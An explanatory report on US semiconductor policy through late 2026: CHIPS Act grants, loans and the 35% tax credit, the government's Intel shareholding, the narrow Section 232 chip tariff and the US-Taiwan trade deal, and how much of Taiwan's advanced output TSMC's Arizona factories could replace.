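A leading-edge chip factory costs more in Arizona than in Taiwan or South Korea, and the US government offers companies money to make up the difference. Under the CHIPS Act, the Commerce Department negotiates grants and loans with individual companies, and any company that builds a qualifying factory can claim a tax credit. Since August 2025 Commerce has also taken shares in some of the companies it funds.

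### How much more does an American factory cost?

In 2020 Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) estimated that building a factory in the United States and running it for ten years costs about 30% more than in Taiwan, South Korea or Singapore. They attributed 40% to 70% of the gap to subsidies from foreign governments, and most of the rest to more expensive construction, labour and utilities. SIA's members stood to gain from American subsidies, so they had a reason to find a large gap. But in 2022 TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, who thought the American effort to expand domestic chipmaking would be futile, put the gap at 50%.

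Some later estimates are much lower. In 2025 Dan Hutcheson of the research firm TechInsights calculated that processing a wafer in Arizona costs TSMC less than 10% more than in Taiwan. Most of a wafer's cost comes from the machines, which cost about the same everywhere. American technicians earn far more than Taiwanese ones, but an automated factory employs so few people that wages add little to the total. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, also said in 2025 that her company pays 5% to 20% more for chips from Arizona, though this compares TSMC's prices, not its costs.

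The low figures are for a factory that is already running, and the American disadvantage is probably larger during construction. A new factory takes two to five years to become operational, according to *Semiconductors* (2025), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors. Some analysts partly blame slower American construction on a shortage of workers experienced in building such factories. Delay is expensive because the company has already spent billions of dollars and has no chips to sell, while its rivals move on to the next node.

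### Grants and loans

In the CHIPS Act, Congress set aside $39 billion for factories and $11 billion for research. The Commerce Department could use up to $6 billion of the factory money to back as much as $75 billion in loans and loan guarantees, because the government expects borrowers to repay most of what it lends. Congress later reserved another $3.5 billion for Secure Enclave, a programme to make advanced chips for the armed forces and intelligence agencies.

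A company applies with details of its site, customers, finances and workforce plans. If Commerce likes the project, it and the company sign nonbinding preliminary terms. Officials then examine the company's claims more closely and negotiate a final contract. Commerce did not announce its first final award until September 2024, two years after the act became law. By July 2026 it had promised about $31.7 billion in grants to 24 companies and $6.8 billion in loans to three of them. Three of the five newest recipients produce metals, magnets or rare earths rather than chips.

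Commerce pays companies in stages as they reach milestones set in their contracts, such as finishing a building, installing equipment or reaching a minimum level of production. GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026) describes three kinds of date that apply. A company that misses the "anticipated" date loses nothing. If it misses the later due date, it forfeits the payment for that milestone. If it fails to finish the whole project by a third date, Commerce can demand back money it has already paid.

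Many contracts also require a company to share its profits with the government if they far exceed the company's forecast. Commerce wanted these clauses to discourage applicants from understating their projects' profitability to get a bigger grant, and did not expect to earn much from them.

By April 2026 Commerce had paid out $13.1 billion, or 42% of the grants it had awarded. Intel received $7.9 billion of this, on special terms described below. The other companies had received about $5.2 billion, or 22% of their $23.3 billion in awards. This low share does not mean that the projects are failing. Companies had met every due date so far, although nine unfinished milestones were behind their anticipated dates.

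| Company | Grant | Loan | Paid so far | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intel | $7.87 billion | none | all | Commerce has dropped the remaining milestones. Intel expects to open its Ohio factory in 2030, not 2026. |
| TSMC | $6.57 billion | up to $5 billion | at least $1.5 billion, by TSMC's account | The first Arizona factory is making chips. The second should start in 2027. |
| Micron | $6.44 billion | none | no published figure | Work in New York began in January 2026. The first factory there should open in 2030, not 2028. |
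| Samsung | $4.75 billion | none | no published figure | The factory in Taylor, Texas, missed its original 2024 opening date. |

The reasons for the delays vary, and a grant can fix only some of them. The Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026) reports that TSMC postponed its first Arizona factory in 2023 because it could not find enough people to install the equipment. Local unions objected when it tried to bring workers from Taiwan, and the two sides did not settle until December. Micron's New York site includes more than 200 acres of wetland, so it needed a federal environmental review. Intel slowed its Ohio project because it lacked customers, and said in July 2025 that it might cancel the factory if it did not find more. The grant programme itself caused some delay, as TSMC cited uncertainty about its award when it postponed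 its second factory.

The Trump administration wanted more investment for the same money. In March 2025 Trump asked Congress to get rid of the CHIPS Act, and in June Lutnick said that a grant of "4% or less" of a project's value seemed more appropriate. TSMC and Micron got below 4% by promising to invest more, even though Micron's grant rose by $275 million. No company has publicly given up part of its grant to reach Lutnick's figure. Samsung's grant is still 12.8% of the $37 billion it planned to spend in Texas.

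A company that accepts a grant must limit its expansion in China for ten years. It may not expand an advanced chip factory there by more than 5%, or a factory for older chips by more than 10% unless at least 85% of the output goes into products used in China. Commerce can reclaim the entire grant from a company that breaks these rules, and a similar ten-year restriction applies to the tax credit. The limits matter most to Samsung and SK Hynix, which make a large share of their memory chips in China. Because Commerce measures expansion in wafers, the two companies can still increase their output by fitting more memory onto each wafer, provided BIS allows them to obtain the equipment.

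### The tax credit

The tax credit is simpler and, for most large factories, worth more. A company that builds a plant to make chips or chipmaking machines can claim a percentage of what it spends on the building and equipment. Congress set the rate at 25% in 2022 and raised it in 2025 to 35% for property that enters service after that year. A company that owes too little tax to use the credit can take it as a direct payment, as BDO's *Section 48D Credit Opportunities for Semiconductor Manufacturing and Production Equipment Companies* explains. This matters to a company like Intel, which lost a great deal of money in 2024.

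According to The Tax Adviser's *CHIPS Act final regs offer many taxpayer friendly provisions*, property qualifies for the tax credit only if it is tangible, loses value over time for tax purposes, and is integral to running the factory. Land fails the second test, and an ordinary office block fails the third. Many suppliers of chemicals and gases don't qualify, and SEMI, the trade association for equipment and materials companies, wants Congress to include them.

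To qualify for the advanced manufacturing investment credit, companies must start construction by December 31, 2026, a deadline Congress has not changed. 박 (2026) reported in late November, in *관세로 압박하고 세액공제 연장 추진…美 반도체 투자 유치 총력* for the South Korean site iNews24, that a bill to extend it by five years had gone to the Senate Finance Committee. John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, and Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, introduced the bill on November 19. Samsung's main American factories are in Texas, and TSMC's are in Arizona. In the committee's *Crapo, Wyden Reaffirm Commitment to Extending Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit*, its leaders promised to work for an extension. They come from Idaho, where Micron has large plants, and Oregon, where Intel does.

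Missing the deadline would do less immediate damage than it might seem. Tax rules count construction as started once a company has done significant physical work or spent 5% of the cost, and the company then generally has ten years to bring the property into service. A company that breaks ground this month could therefore claim the credit on a factory that opens in the 2030s, but companies still looking for a site would lose out.

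Unlike the grants, the credit has no overall limit. In 2022 the Congressional Budget Office expected it to cost about $24 billion over ten years. Companies have since announced more than $825 billion of chip investment in the United States. If they spend half of that on qualifying property, a 35% credit will cost about $144 billion, almost four times the budget for factory grants.

### What the money covers for a $20 billion factory

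Suppose a factory in the United States costs $20 billion to build and equip and $2 billion a year to run, or $40 billion over ten years. If that is 30% more than in Taiwan, the same factory would cost $30.8 billion there, which is $9.2 billion less.

The credit covers up to 35% of the $20 billion, or $7 billion. GAO found that the grants awarded by July 2025 covered between 4.6% and 38.8% of a project's capital cost, with a median of 14.2%. A median grant would add $2.8 billion to the full credit, for a total of $9.8 billion, slightly more than the gap. The result depends heavily on the size of the gap, as the same calculation shows for a difference of 10% or 50%.

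| US cost above Taiwan's | Ten-year gap | Left after the credit | Left after the credit and a median grant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | $3.6 billion | none ($3.4 billion too much) | none ($6.2 billion too much) |
| 30% | $9.2 billion | $2.2 billion | none ($0.6 billion too much) |
| 50% | $13.3 billion | $6.3 billion | $3.5 billion |

If Hutcheson's estimate holds for the whole life of a factory, the government is paying far more than it needs to. If Chang's estimate does, companies still lose money by choosing Arizona and must have other reasons to go there, such as tariffs or customers who want a second source. The example leaves out state subsidies, tax on the grant, and the benefit to the company of receiving the government's money early while the higher running costs come later.

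A company planning a factory now cannot count on the median grant. Commerce has already promised about 89% of the money, and a grant at Lutnick's 4% would provide only $0.8 billion. Together with the tax credit, that would leave $1.4 billion of the middle estimate uncovered. With neither the credit nor a grant, the company would have to cover the full $9.2 billion.

### How Intel's grant became a shareholding

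In early August 2025, Trump called on Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his ties to China. Tan met Trump at the White House on August 11. Later that month, a Commerce Department lawyer, David Shapiro, phoned Intel's finance chief with the government's terms. Intel would hand over about 10% of its shares, and the government would release money it had already promised.

Intel's notes of the call have since come out in court. According to *Rejection will have consequences* (Stan, 2026), Shapiro warned against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation" and said that Trump expected to announce a deal that Friday. He accepted that the board could refuse, but said he could not predict the consequences. He also told Intel to consider the value of having the administration on its side, including with customers. The minutes record that the directors did not find the terms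 attractive "in their current form", but they approved the deal two days later.

The government received 9.9% of Intel in return for releasing $8.9 billion, made up of the remaining $5.7 billion of Intel's factory grant and $3.2 billion from the Secure Enclave program. The Commerce Department had already promised Intel this money, and Trump said that the United States had paid nothing for the shares. But under the original contract, Intel still had to meet milestones before it could collect the rest of its factory grant. Commerce removed those milestones and agreed to treat all six Intel projects as complete once the company had spent $7.865 billion on eligible costs, which it found Intel had already done.

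On July 15, 2026, the government's Intel shares were worth $44.6 billion, five times their value when it acquired them. With an ordinary grant, taxpayers would have received little or none of that gain. The government also has the right to buy another 5% of Intel at $20 a share if the company's stake in its manufacturing business falls below 51%. Intel's finance chief said the deal was meant to deter the company from selling that much of the business. The deterrent is now much stronger, because at July's price of $103 a share, using that right would cost the other shareholders roughly $18 billion.

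The gain on the shares has not paid for a factory, however. Commerce could once withhold money if Intel did not build in Ohio, but it no longer even requires reports on the old milestones. Intel is continuing with the Ohio factory, and in August 2026 it planned a $15 billion share sale, later raised to $20 billion, partly to pay for the factory. Lutnick approved of the sale but the government did not take part, according to Semafor's *Lip-Bu Tan sought US blessing for Intel’s stock sale* (2026). Intel can raise this money because investors now expect it to find customers. The government's shareholding may have encouraged them, but the boom in demand for AI chips would have helped Intel anyway.

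From the start, critics objected to the lack of conditions. A September 2025 letter to Lutnick, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), described Intel as "a failing company" that had received billions "with no meaningful strings attached". The description of Intel as failing now looks less accurate, but GAO's account supports the criticism about conditions. Intel also warned investors that the government's shareholding could have "adverse consequences", according to SiliconANGLE's *Intel warns of potential business risks related to US government’s investment* (2025).

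The shareholding also creates a conflict of interest, because Commerce regulates chip exports, awards grants to Intel's competitors and now profits when Intel's shares rise. Shapiro's remark about customers suggests that officials were willing to use the government's influence to help a company it partly owned. A company considering a twenty-year investment also has to ask whether a later administration will reopen its contract too.

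The legal basis for the government's shareholdings is disputed. Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican who drafted the foundation of the CHIPS Act, said the law was never intended to let the government take a major stake in a company like Intel. *Trump Administration's Dealing in Companies Is on Shaky Ground*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, counts about 30 such deals across several industries and criticises the administration's "elastic interpretation of federal law". An Intel shareholder, Richard Paisner, sued the board and the Commerce Department in March 2026, alleging that the directors gave in to extortion. Intel's lawyers reply that the board negotiated and won better terms, including immediate release of the money. A federal judge is due to hear the case on December 10.

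Commerce has continued to ask for shares, mostly in much smaller companies. It now owns part of xLight, a start-up that received $150 million to develop a new light source for EUV machines. xLight's executive chairman is Pat Gelsinger, Intel's former chief executive. In July 2026 Commerce signed letters of intent to invest $874 million in seven more companies in return for minority stakes (Nazzaro, 2026, *Commerce Department quietly announces 7 new equity stakes in private companies*). GlobalFoundries, an American foundry that makes older kinds of chips, could receive up to $300 million. A year earlier, the company had stressed that the government held no stake in it.

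These later deals draw on the research budget and should do little to bring leading-edge production from Taiwan in the next few years. Unlike Intel, the companies in these deals know what they must give in return before they accept the money.

### Would companies have built the factories anyway?

Announced investment is weak evidence that the subsidies work, because companies may never finish the projects they announce and have an incentive to credit the subsidies while asking Congress to renew them. The subsidies work to the extent that companies build factories in the United States that they would otherwise have built abroad or not at all.

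Some of the money clearly paid for decisions that companies had already made. If a factory was under construction when Biden signed the act, its owner could claim the tax credit on everything spent after that day. In 2025 Congress gave the extra ten percentage points to factories that companies had started years earlier, when the rate was lower. Intel had already incurred the costs that Commerce accepted in place of its milestones. Commerce's selection criteria for chip factories also did not include a separate test of whether a project needed the money. It used that test only in its second round, for suppliers of materials and equipment, though it looked at expected profits in both rounds.

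The prospect of subsidies also appears to have changed what companies did. GlobalFoundries announced a second factory in New York in 2021 but, according to local media, was waiting for the act to pass before it submitted construction plans. A 2026 National Bureau of Economic Research working paper by Bilge Erten and colleagues, summarised by the Congressional Research Service, found that companies in the American chip industry began to hire in anticipation of government money as early as June 2021, when the Senate passed an earlier version of the bill. A simple comparison of the industry before and after August 2022 would therefore miss part of the effect. But hiring is only an indirect sign of investment, and in 2021 a worldwide chip shortage gave companies another reason to expand.

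The effect has since become harder to isolate, because tariffs and demand for AI chips now also encourage companies to build in the United States. TSMC brought forward its second Arizona factory by a year, which an executive attributed to AI customers. Michel (2026), in *CHIPS Act Tax Credit*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the credit a data centre subsidy and argues that Congress should let it expire. Gelsinger defends the credit, arguing that tariffs give companies a reason to build in the United States but the credit makes the investment affordable.

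Michel's case is strongest for factories that make AI chips, because their customers are already competing for every wafer. It is weaker for the older chips used in cars and weapons, where profits are lower and Chinese companies are adding capacity quickly. Only about 10% of the grant money awarded by January 2025 went to projects to make current-generation and older chips, while leading-edge logic received 59%.

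## How do tariffs and trade deals move production, and how much has moved?

A broad tariff on imported chips would give companies a reason to build factories in the United States at no cost to the government. The Trump administration has threatened one since 2025, but by early December 2026 it had imposed only a very narrow version. It has also used the threat in trade talks, above all with Taiwan. Since early 2025, TSMC has raised its planned spending in Arizona from $65 billion to $265 billion, but only its first factory there is making chips.

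### The tariff in force

Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security after the Commerce Department investigates them. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) opened an investigation into semiconductors in April 2025. According to *Initial Section 232 Actions on Semiconductors, Critical Minerals Announced*, by the trade law firm Cassidy Levy Kent, Commerce never precisely defined the investigation's scope, which ran from bare wafers to leading-edge chips and the machines that make them.

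Commerce reported in December 2025 that these imports threatened national security. Trump summarised its findings the next month in a proclamation, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026). The United States uses about a quarter of the world's chips but "fully manufactures" only about 10% of those it needs. Commerce recommended acting in two phases, of which only the first has happened. In the first, the government would negotiate with other countries and put a 25% tariff on "a very narrow category" of chips. In the second, it would impose broader tariffs at a "significant" rate, with discounts for companies that invest in American production.

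The 25% tariff took effect on January 15, 2026. It applies only to chips that fall within one of two bands, and to machines containing those chips. Each band sets limits on memory speed and on total processing performance (TPP), which is how many trillion operations a chip can do per second, multiplied by the bit length of the operation.

| | TPP | Memory speed (gigabytes per second) |
| --- | --- | --- |
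| First band | 14,000 to 17,500 | 4,500 to 5,000 |
| Nvidia H200 | about 15,800 | 4,800 |
| Second band | 20,800 to 21,100 | 5,800 to 6,200 |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 |
| Nvidia H100 (outside both) | about 15,800 | 3,350 |
| Nvidia B200 (outside both) | about 36,000 | 8,000 |

The bands fit the H200 and the MI325X so closely that officials probably drew them around these two products. Even these chips are exempt if the importer will use them in a large American data centre, in research, in a start-up, for repairs, or in several other ways inside the country. The law firm White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* therefore describes the tariff as applying to chips not intended for use in the United States. The proclamation also denies importers the refund they can normally claim when they re-export goods. The tariff mainly charges 25% on AI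 chips that pass through the country on their way to China, so it gives companies little reason to build a factory in Arizona.

The B200 and Nvidia's later chips fall outside both of the tariff's bands, so they would not be subject to it even without the data centre exemption. By 2026 these chips made up most of what American AI companies were buying. Press accounts nonetheless tend to credit the exemption for sparing the AI industry. Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, calls it the reason that $143.2 billion of computer processing units entered the country in the first half of 2026 almost untouched by the tariff.

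A wider tariff would affect importers immediately. At 25%, the duty on $143.2 billion of imports would be about $36 billion for six months. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, which represents large technology companies, estimated in June that charging data centres the 25% rate would cost the economy $90 billion a year and eliminate 243,000 jobs (Stan, 2026, *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*). The association's members would pay much of the duty, and the estimate only makes sense if the tariff also covered newer chips. Stan noted in late August that a Commerce report on the data centre market, due on July 1, had not appeared. The proclamation only requires Commerce to update the president, so officials may have delivered it privately.

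### The broad tariff that has not arrived

In August 2025, Trump said he would put a 100% tariff on chips and exempt companies that were building in the United States. On September 2, 2026, Lutnick announced a similar plan for a broad tariff that would spare companies that commit to American manufacturing, according to Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*. iNews24 reported that he gave no rate, starting date or list of products.

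Three months later the administration had still not imposed it. On December 4, after a ceremony at TSMC's Arizona site, Trump warned that companies without American plants could face tariffs of up to 300%, depending on the industry, according to *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire* (Lee, 2026). He had mentioned the same figure in August 2025.

The plan is hard to carry out because the administration also wants American companies to build AI data centres quickly, and American factories cannot yet supply most of the chips. Exempting companies that invest in the United States would avoid some of the damage. But TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron all have projects there, so a blanket exemption would leave few large suppliers to pay the tariff. For the tariff to have much effect, the government would have to limit how many chips each company could import duty-free, as it does in its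 agreement with Taiwan.

Other tariffs mostly don't apply to chips either. Trump's "reciprocal" tariffs on most countries lost their legal basis in early 2026. The administration replaced them first with a temporary 10% duty and then, in July, with duties under Section 301, a law against unfair foreign trade practices (TechNews, *美公布 301 調查結果，台灣適用稅率 10%*, 2026). In November it proposed further Section 301 duties on countries that it accuses of building too many factories. The official notice excludes semiconductors because Section 232 already covers them, as 안 (2026) reported in the South Korean newspaper *Electronic Times*, although Lee describes the proposed duties of up to 25% on South Korean goods as pressure on Samsung and SK Hynix. In August, however, the White House put a 15% tariff and minimum prices on products made from polysilicon, a raw material for chip wafers and solar panels,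 according to BNN Bloomberg's *Trump unveils trade actions to compete with China on solar and chips* (2026).

### What Taiwan agreed to

The United States and Taiwan signed a memorandum on investment in January 2026 and a wider trade agreement in February. The U.S. Department of Commerce's fact sheet, *Restoring American Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership Through an Agreement on Trade & Investment*, lists the main terms. Taiwanese companies are to invest at least $250 billion in American chip, energy and AI production. Taiwan's government will provide another $250 billion in credit guarantees to help smaller suppliers borrow. In return, the United States capped its reciprocal tariff on Taiwanese goods at 15% and promised chipmakers that invest there better terms under any future Section 232 tariff.

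The second $250 billion is in loan guarantees, so the two sums do not add up to $500 billion of factories. A guarantee costs Taiwan money only if a borrower fails to repay, and some of the guaranteed loans may pay for projects that also count towards the first $250 billion. The fact sheet has no schedule and doesn't name the companies. If TSMC's July pledge of $100 billion counts towards the first $250 billion, other companies still have to invest up to $150 billion.

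While a Taiwanese chipmaker is building a factory in the United States, it may import up to 2.5 times the factory's planned capacity without paying Section 232 duties, and it pays a reduced rate on anything above that. Once the factory is finished, the duty-free allowance falls to 1.5 times its capacity.

Suppose a Taiwanese foundry makes 60,000 wafers of chips a month in Taiwan to sell to American customers, and starts building a factory in the United States with capacity for 20,000 wafers a month.

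| | During construction | After completion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Made in the United States | 0 | 20,000 |
| Imported duty-free | 50,000 | 30,000 |
| Imported at the reduced rate | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Total sold to American customers | 60,000 | 60,000 |

The allowance falls by exactly as much as the new factory makes, so the company pays duty on the same 10,000 wafers before and after the factory opens. To avoid all duty, it would have to build capacity equal to 40% of its American sales, or 24,000 wafers a month in this case. This may be where Lutnick got his demand for 40%, though he has described it as a share of Taiwan's production or supply chain, which is a larger amount.

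If each wafer sells for $20,000 and the tariff is 25%, the allowance would save the company $5,000 per wafer, or $3 billion a year on 50,000 wafers a month. The middle estimate in the previous section puts the extra cost of running a $20 billion factory in the United States at $9.2 billion over ten years. The savings from a broad tariff with this formula would cover that in just over three years, far faster than a grant would.

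The formula also has gaps. The allowance depends on capacity, so a half-empty factory would earn as much as a full one. A company also gets its full benefit before it makes any chips in the US, and the only check on delay is that officials must approve the construction period. The fact sheet doesn't explain whether they will count wafers, chips or dollars, or how they will treat chips that arrive inside servers. Focus Taiwan reported that when the two sides signed the memorandum, Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, said they had not settled the final rates and quotas. The US Trade Representative's February *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* promises only "preferential treatment". The allowance saves Taiwanese companies almost nothing until the broad tariff exists.

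### TSMC's pledges and its building sites

By April 2024, TSMC had committed $65 billion to three factories in Arizona. In March 2025 it added $100 billion for three more factories, two packaging plants and a research centre, and in July 2026 it added another $100 billion for four more plants. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) credits the trade agreement for the latest increase. The agreement may have helped, but demand for AI chips would have justified much of the expansion anyway. TSMC had also bought the land before the agreement. In January Lutnick told reporters that the company had just bought "hundreds of acres" next to its site and needed time to consult its board, according to Malay Mail (2026).

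The right figure for TSMC's planned US investment is $265 billion, the company's own number, because TSMC would be spending the money. On December 4, 2026, its chairman, C.C. Wei, announced an additional $100 billion alongside Trump in Phoenix, and Trump said this brought the total to $365 billion. *Chip giant TSMC announces surprise $100B US investment* (Stimson, 2026) repeated that total. But Wei was referring to the July pledge, and TSMC told Reuters the same day that its investment "remains US$265 billion". A White House official still stood by $365 billion (Coglianese, 2026, *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory*).

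Even that is a plan with no deadline. The state of the building work is a better guide to what Arizona will produce.

| TSMC Arizona | Process | Status | Volume production |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First factory | 4nm | operating | since late 2024 |
| Second factory | 3nm | building finished, installation of equipment planned for 2026 | second half of 2027 |
| Third factory | 2nm and A16 (1.6nm) | construction began in April 2025 | by about 2030 |
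| Fourth factory | 2nm and A16 | TSMC was seeking permits in January 2026 | no date |
| Fifth factory | newer than A16 | ground broken on December 4, 2026 | no date |
| Seven other chip and packaging plants | various | mostly plans; TSMC was seeking permits for the first packaging plant in January 2026 | no date |

### What the first factory produces

TSMC doesn't publish its Arizona output. It planned for 20,000 wafers a month when it announced its first factory there in 2020, and most outside estimates of current output are between 20,000 and 30,000. Analysts put TSMC's total output at the 5nm generation and newer at roughly 300,000 to 400,000 wafers a month, so Arizona's share is somewhere between 5% and 10%.

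The chips seem to be as good as those from Taiwan. In October 2024 Rick Cassidy, who ran TSMC's American business, said that the yield, or share of chips that work, was about four percentage points higher in Phoenix than at comparable factories in Taiwan. This was the company's own figure and came from early production, but Apple, AMD and Nvidia have all since ordered chips from the Phoenix factory. The yield and these orders have largely removed the worry that American workers could not run a leading-edge plant.

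Cost has not stopped the expansion either. In 2025 TSMC told investors its new factories abroad, including those in Japan and Germany, would cut its gross margin by two to three percentage points at first and three to four later. Its margin was close to 60% at the time, so it can afford this, especially since customers pay more for chips made in America.

Arizona is much further behind in technology. Taiwan started making 3nm chips in volume at the end of 2022, almost five years before Arizona is due to. TSMC began 2nm production in Taiwan in late 2025, and Arizona may not follow until close to 2030. TSMC has said that about 30% of its capacity at 2nm and newer will be in Arizona once the site there is complete. That figure is for the $165 billion plan, which had no completion date.

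### What still has to happen in Taiwan

Most AI chips made in Arizona still have to cross the Pacific for advanced packaging. TSMC has begun planning its own packaging plants in Arizona, but an American company, Amkor, will probably open one there first. Amkor is building a $7 billion plant in Peoria, near Phoenix, and expects to start production in early 2028. Intel already does advanced packaging in New Mexico, but it uses a different method, so a customer would have to redesign its product to switch.

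SK Hynix broke ground in August 2026 on a $4 billion plant in Indiana that will stack and package high-bandwidth memory (HBM), with mass production due in the second half of 2029. The memory chips in those stacks will still come mainly from South Korea. So even if an AI chip were made in Arizona and packaged in Peoria, removing the dependence on Taiwan for those two steps, it would still need parts from Asia.

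TSMC also develops its new processes in Taiwan. Its main research centre, in Hsinchu, has room for more than 7,000 people and is close to the factories that first use each process. Engineers can walk from the laboratory to the production line to fix problems, which are constant in a new process's first year. The Arizona factories then copy a process that already works. If a war cut them off from Taiwan, they could probably keep making their current chips for a while, but they would lose the people who know how to make the next generation.

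They would also lose a source of staff. In August 2024 about half of TSMC's roughly 2,200 employees in Arizona had come from Taiwan. Wei expects the full site to need 18,000 employees. American universities and technical colleges can train many of them, but learning to find the cause of a bad batch of wafers takes years of work in a factory.

Taiwan's government also keeps the newest technology at home. A law passed in 2025 lets it block investments abroad that would harm national security. Officials used to require that factories abroad stay at least one generation behind, and in late 2025 they said the gap should be two. The table shows how the stricter rule fits with TSMC's plans, if officials count A16 as a separate generation.

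| Newest process in Taiwan | Newest process allowed abroad | TSMC's plan for Arizona |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2nm (from late 2025) | 4nm | 4nm, in production |
| A16 (due around the end of 2026) | 3nm | 3nm in 2027 |
| 1.4nm (due in 2028) | 2nm | 2nm by about 2030 |

TSMC can therefore follow its schedule without breaking the rule, which probably constrains it little, since it would start new processes near its laboratories anyway. But Trump said on December 4 that the fifth factory would be the first to make 1.4nm chips, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Says TSMC’s Planned Arizona Investment Will Reach $365 Billion* (2026). TSMC plans to start that process in Taiwan, and Taiwan's rule would not allow it in Arizona until two newer generations were in production in Taiwan. Unless Trump was mistaken, Taiwan would have to give up a rule that it regards as part of its security.

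### Intel, Samsung and the memory companies

Intel is the only American company that develops leading-edge logic processes. It considers its newest, 18A, a competitor to TSMC's 2nm. Intel began volume production on 18A in Arizona in late 2025 and has so far used it mostly for its own processors. Samsung runs an older factory in Austin and is equipping another in Taylor, Texas, to make 2nm chips. The Taylor factory lacked a large customer until July 2025, when Samsung won a $16.5 billion contract to make chips for Tesla.

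Neither plant depends on Taiwan's engineers or export rules, so both could matter more in a crisis than their current sales suggest, but only to customers that had already designed chips for these plants.

Micron expects its first new factory in Idaho to produce wafers in mid-2027, well before its New York site. The factory does little to reduce dependence on Taiwan's logic chips, though it would move some of Micron's memory production out of Taiwan and Japan.

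SK Hynix's other American project shows that pledged investment may never happen. Its subsidiary Solidigm planned to spend about $45 billion on two plants in upstate New York to make flash memory, which keeps data when the power is off. Solidigm meant to pay for them partly with profits from a factory in Dalian, China, which it wanted to expand. Lee reports that SK Hynix could not get US licences to send more American equipment to Dalian, and that Solidigm has now scrapped the New York plants.

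### How much of Taiwan's output could American factories replace?

American customers account for about three-quarters of TSMC's revenue. If they also take three-quarters of its advanced wafers, we can estimate how much of their supply would survive the loss of Taiwan. The figures below are rough assumptions based on published plans and outside estimates. Those for 2030 describe a case in which three Arizona factories are running and TSMC has kept expanding in Taiwan.

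| Advanced wafers a month | 2026 | 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TSMC's total | 350,000 | 550,000 |
| Bought by American customers | 262,500 | 412,500 |
| Made in Arizona | 25,000 | 80,000 |
| Arizona's share of what American customers buy | about 10% | about 19% |

If the third factory opens late and Arizona makes only 50,000 wafers a month in 2030, the share falls to 12%. These estimates also assume that Arizona sends everything it makes to American customers and gets all the chemicals, spare parts and expert help it needs.

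In 2024 Boston Consulting Group and the SIA forecast that the United States would have 28% of the world's capacity below 10nm by 2032. That figure is higher partly because it includes Intel's and Samsung's factories. But customers could not move their TSMC designs to those factories in the first year, when the shortage would be worst.

For AI chips, the position today is worse than the 10% figure implies. Most of the processors made in Arizona for Nvidia could not be finished without Taiwan's packaging plants, so American factories could cover almost none of the shortfall. This should improve sharply around 2028 if Amkor's plant opens on time and is large enough. In a blockade, a $7 billion packaging plant could then add more to the supply of AI chips than another leading-edge factory, because the factory's chips would be useless until they were packaged.

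## What keeps the United States ahead in chip technology?

American companies lead in chip design and design software, and share the lead in chipmaking machines with Dutch and Japanese companies. TSMC leads in manufacturing, and South Korean companies lead in memory. The US government has tried to strengthen the American position with research money, tax breaks and export promotion. Its immigration rules also affect which engineers companies can hire. There is little evidence yet of what the research money has achieved, because the Commerce Department has spent less than 5% of it.

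### Who leads in what

The distances in this table are rough, and some of them measure sales because the products themselves are about equally good.

| Layer | Leading US company | Leading foreign company | Distance in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI chip design | Nvidia | Huawei (China) | Nvidia's B200 is over four times as fast as Huawei's Ascend 950 |
| Phone chip design | Qualcomm | MediaTek (Taiwan) | small |
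| Design software | Synopsys | Siemens EDA (Germany) | Synopsys sells more than twice as much |
| Lithography machines | none | ASML (Netherlands) | ASML is the only seller of EUV machines |
| Other factory machines | Applied Materials | Tokyo Electron (Japan) | small, and the leader varies by type of machine |
| Leading-edge manufacturing | Intel | TSMC (Taiwan) | same generation, but TSMC has denser chips and far more customers |
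| High-bandwidth memory | Micron | SK Hynix (South Korea) | same generation, but SK Hynix sells more than twice as much |

The American lead is largest in AI chips. Nvidia's closest rivals, AMD and Google, are also American. Programmers have been writing code for Nvidia's CUDA software since 2007, which makes it expensive for them to switch to other chips. Huawei's AI chips are slower partly because US export controls prevent the company from using TSMC. Its engineers might design a much faster chip if TSMC could make it. Foreign designers are stronger in other kinds of chips. For example, nearly every phone processor, including Apple's and Qualcomm's, uses an instruction set from Arm, a British company with a Japanese owner.

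Much of the American success in chip design depends on Taiwan. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, points out that US companies take more than half of the world's chip revenue. It argues that they can do so because foundries spare them the tens of billions of dollars it would cost to build a factory, and they spend that money on research instead. On this view, TSMC's manufacturing lead is part of the American lead as long as American companies can buy from it.

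### Intel's 18A against TSMC's 2nm

Intel's 18A and TSMC's 2nm process both entered volume production in late 2025. According to *Intel's 18A production starts before TSMC's competing N2 tech* (Tom's Hardware), TSMC's process can fit 313 million transistors into a square millimetre and Intel's can fit 238 million, which makes TSMC's almost a third denser.

The difference may be smaller in practice because Intel moved the wires that carry power to the back of the chip, which leaves more room for transistors and signal wires on the front. Tom's Hardware thinks the two processes could therefore be very close, and reports that analysts expected Intel's to be faster and more efficient. But the extra work on the back of the wafer probably makes 18A more expensive.

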